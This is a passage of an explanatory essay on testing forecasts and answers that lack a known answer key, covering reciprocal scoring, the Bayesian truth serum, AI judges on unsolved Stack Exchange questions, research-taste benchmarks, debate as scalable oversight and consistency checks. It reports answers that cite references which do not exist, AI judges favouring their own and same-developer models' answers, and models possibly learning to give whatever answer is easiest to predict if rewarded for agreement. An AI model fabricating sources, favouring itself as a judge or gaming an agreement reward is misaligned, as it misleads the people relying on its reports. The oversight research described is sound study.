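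Nobody can check the figure of 40,000, but the forecasts for no change in policy provide a rough test. They were much too low. The pooled median was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The United States recorded almost 379,000 in 2020 and another 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The teams' ranking of policies partly fits later research, which also found little benefit from banning only large gatherings. But the teams rated the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

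The two teams could agree and still be far off because they drew on the same kinds of material, including published epidemiological models and news stories. Their agreement shows that the ranking didn't depend on who was in which team, but it can't reveal a mistake that both teams took from their sources.

The method also assumes that people will put in the effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they all settle on one of these answers, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. To rule out the lazy answers, the forecasters must know that at least one of them will work hard whatever the others do, and must expect hard work to lead everyone to the same answer.

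A forecaster with rare information has a reason to ignore it, because the other team probably won't have it. Large teams reduce this problem, since someone on the other team is more likely to find the same information. In a survey after the COVID exercise, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the differences were small.

In a 2022 report, Karger and colleagues call such measures a "silver standard" and recommend trusting them only where they have been shown to work, for example by predicting real outcomes. That seems right, and it limits what these measures can establish about questions with no similar outcomes to learn from.

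### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for giving the answer they expect from others, which can discourage someone who knows better. Drazen Prelec designed a way round this in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. People then earn points if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

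score for an answer = ln(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions, and people earn further points if their own predictions are accurate.

Suppose 100 people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Sixty say yes and expect 80% of the group to agree. The other 40 know the capital is Harrisburg but expect 70% of the group to say yes.

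| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 75.8% | −0.23 |
| No | 40% | 23.5% | +0.53 |

The minority gets the better score because its members know both the right answer and the common mistake, so they predict that many people will disagree with them. The people who are wrong don't expect this disagreement.

Prelec proved that honesty is a best strategy if everyone else is honest, the group is large and its members start from the same background beliefs. Under these conditions, someone who holds an opinion has reason to think it is more common than others expect. Karger and colleagues cite a later study in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. But an honest answer can be mistaken, and a scoring formula can't identify Harrisburg as the answer if nobody in the group has heard of it.

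### When the respondents are language models

Both methods work best when people have learned different things, but language models trained on much the same text have largely learned the same things, including the same mistakes.

Suppose two models forecast the effect of a tax. Both forecasts contain the same error from the literature, typically 10 percentage points, and each has its own random error, typically 2 points. The forecasts will usually be about 3 points apart, although each is about 10 points from the truth. Reciprocal scoring measures only the 3-point gap, so it would rate both models as excellent. The close agreement of 241 models on a 10% risk of extinction or disempowerment from AI could also reflect a shared error.

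The truth serum needs an informed minority, and a hundred runs of one model may not include one. If every run answers yes and predicts that all the others will too, the actual and predicted shares of yes answers are both 100%, so the score is ln(1) = 0 even if the answer is wrong. Using several developers' models helps only if some of them have information that the others lack.

Incentives also differ between human forecasters and models. A prize gives people a reason to work harder, but a model promised one in a prompt has no money or reputation at stake. A developer could reward agreement during training, but the models might then learn to give whatever answer is easiest for other models to predict. In the pandemic example, that answer would probably be the 100 million from the quick search.

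### AI judges without an answer key

Another option is to ask a second AI whether the first one's answer is right. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The questions ranged from mathematics to the history of computing, and nobody had answered them for at least two years.

Their AI judge assessed each answer in three steps. It worked out what question the answer would fit and compared that with the real question, then looked for errors of fact and logic, then decided whether the answer was correct and complete. It repeated each step several times and rejected any answer that failed even once. The judge passed 144 of the tested models' answers. People could check 91 of these and found only 10 correct. A common fault, which the judge had missed, was citing references that don't exist.

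Nie and colleagues also tried their judges on 500 exam questions with known answers. Their most precise version used two models that both had to approve. The percentages they report imply these results:

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 65 correct answers | 16 | 49 |
| 435 wrong answers | 24 | 411 |

The judge's verdict was right 85% of the time, but rejecting every answer would have been right 87% of the time. Only 16 of its 40 approvals (40%) were for correct answers.

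The chance that an approved answer is correct depends on how many of the answers were correct to begin with. This judge approved 25% of correct answers and 5.5% of wrong ones. If half the answers had been correct, about 82% of those the same judge approved would have been correct. Today's models answer far more hard questions correctly than those of 2025, so their approved answers to such questions should be more likely to be correct. But nobody knows what share of a model's answers to policy questions is correct, so nobody can say whether an approved answer has a 40% or an 82% chance of being correct.

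The results also depend on the choice of judge. Simple AI judges overrated their own answers and those of models from the same developer, though the three-step procedure removed most of this bias. Four of the five models that Nie and colleagues compared came first under at least one of six judges.

Judging which research is worth doing is harder still, because even the experts' verdicts are opinions. Baig and colleagues found two causes of model error on TASTE, which tests whether models share experts' preferences between AI safety proposals. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question that had prompted the proposals, despite instructions not to. Hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected most.

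More reasoning helped the best model, Claude Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort. Even 60% is only slightly above chance, and no other model Baig and colleagues tested did clearly better than guessing. The test was small, but its results give reason not to assume that models which prove famous theorems are also good judges of research. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness, which are still human opinions.

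### Debate

A judge who can't find the flaw in an argument may recognise it when someone points it out. This is the idea behind debate, in which two models defend opposite answers and a less informed judge decides between them.

The best-known evidence on debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024). Judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. A program confirmed which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some facts they could rely on. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for AI judges.

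Debate's advantage is less clear when the debaters have no hidden text to quote. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate helped AI judges when only the debaters could see the source text. On other tasks, including mathematics and logic, the results were mixed when debate was compared with the judge answering alone.

In both experiments, the researchers knew the answers to the questions and hid them from the judges. Measuring whether debate leads to the truth requires known answers, but the benefit may not carry over to a question like the carbon tax. The evidence from questions without known answers is less encouraging. Gao and Xiao's AI analysts, for example, gained little from reading one another's reviews. Debate is still a good way to collect objections, because a reader can check some of them, such as a claim that a cited study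 doesn't exist, but the judge's verdict deserves much less trust.

### In what order to use the tests

Coherence is a sensible first test because it takes almost no effort to check and a failure is conclusive. Suppose a minister asks a model how likely a new pension reform is to survive until 2050, and it answers 55%. In separate sessions, the model gives the reform a 70% chance of surviving until 2035, and a 60% chance of lasting until 2050 if it gets that far. Multiplying the last two numbers gives 42%, so the three answers can't all be right. The minister can't tell which one is wrong, and Paleka and colleagues' results suggest that adjusting them to fit won't make them more accurate. The minister would do better to ask the model to explain the gap, and to treat the uncertainty as at least as wide as 42% to 55%.

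Next, the minister can reword the question without changing its meaning. She can ask about repeal instead of survival, ask for odds instead of a percentage, and add an irrelevant sentence. The facts and value premises must stay the same, because different values can justify a different answer. If the implied chance of survival ranges from 30% to 65%, the original 55% depended heavily on the wording.

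Independent sources come last because they take the most work. A source is independent to the extent that its mistakes have different causes from the model's. A second language model is therefore a weak choice, and a count of how long similar reforms have lasted in other countries is much better. An actuary can also help, if the minister asks for an estimate before revealing the model's. If 12 of 40 comparable reforms lasted 25 years, that 30% rate would be a good reason to doubt the model's 55% estimate, unless the model can produce an explanation of why this reform is likely to last longer than most.

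If the answer passes all three tests, the minister can combine its probabilities in a calculation without contradiction and treat 55% as the model's stable estimate. Any further confidence that 55% is close to the truth has to come from the independent sources, and can be no stronger than they are. Passing the tests would not justify calling 55% a measured risk or trusting the model's untested forecast of the reform's cost.
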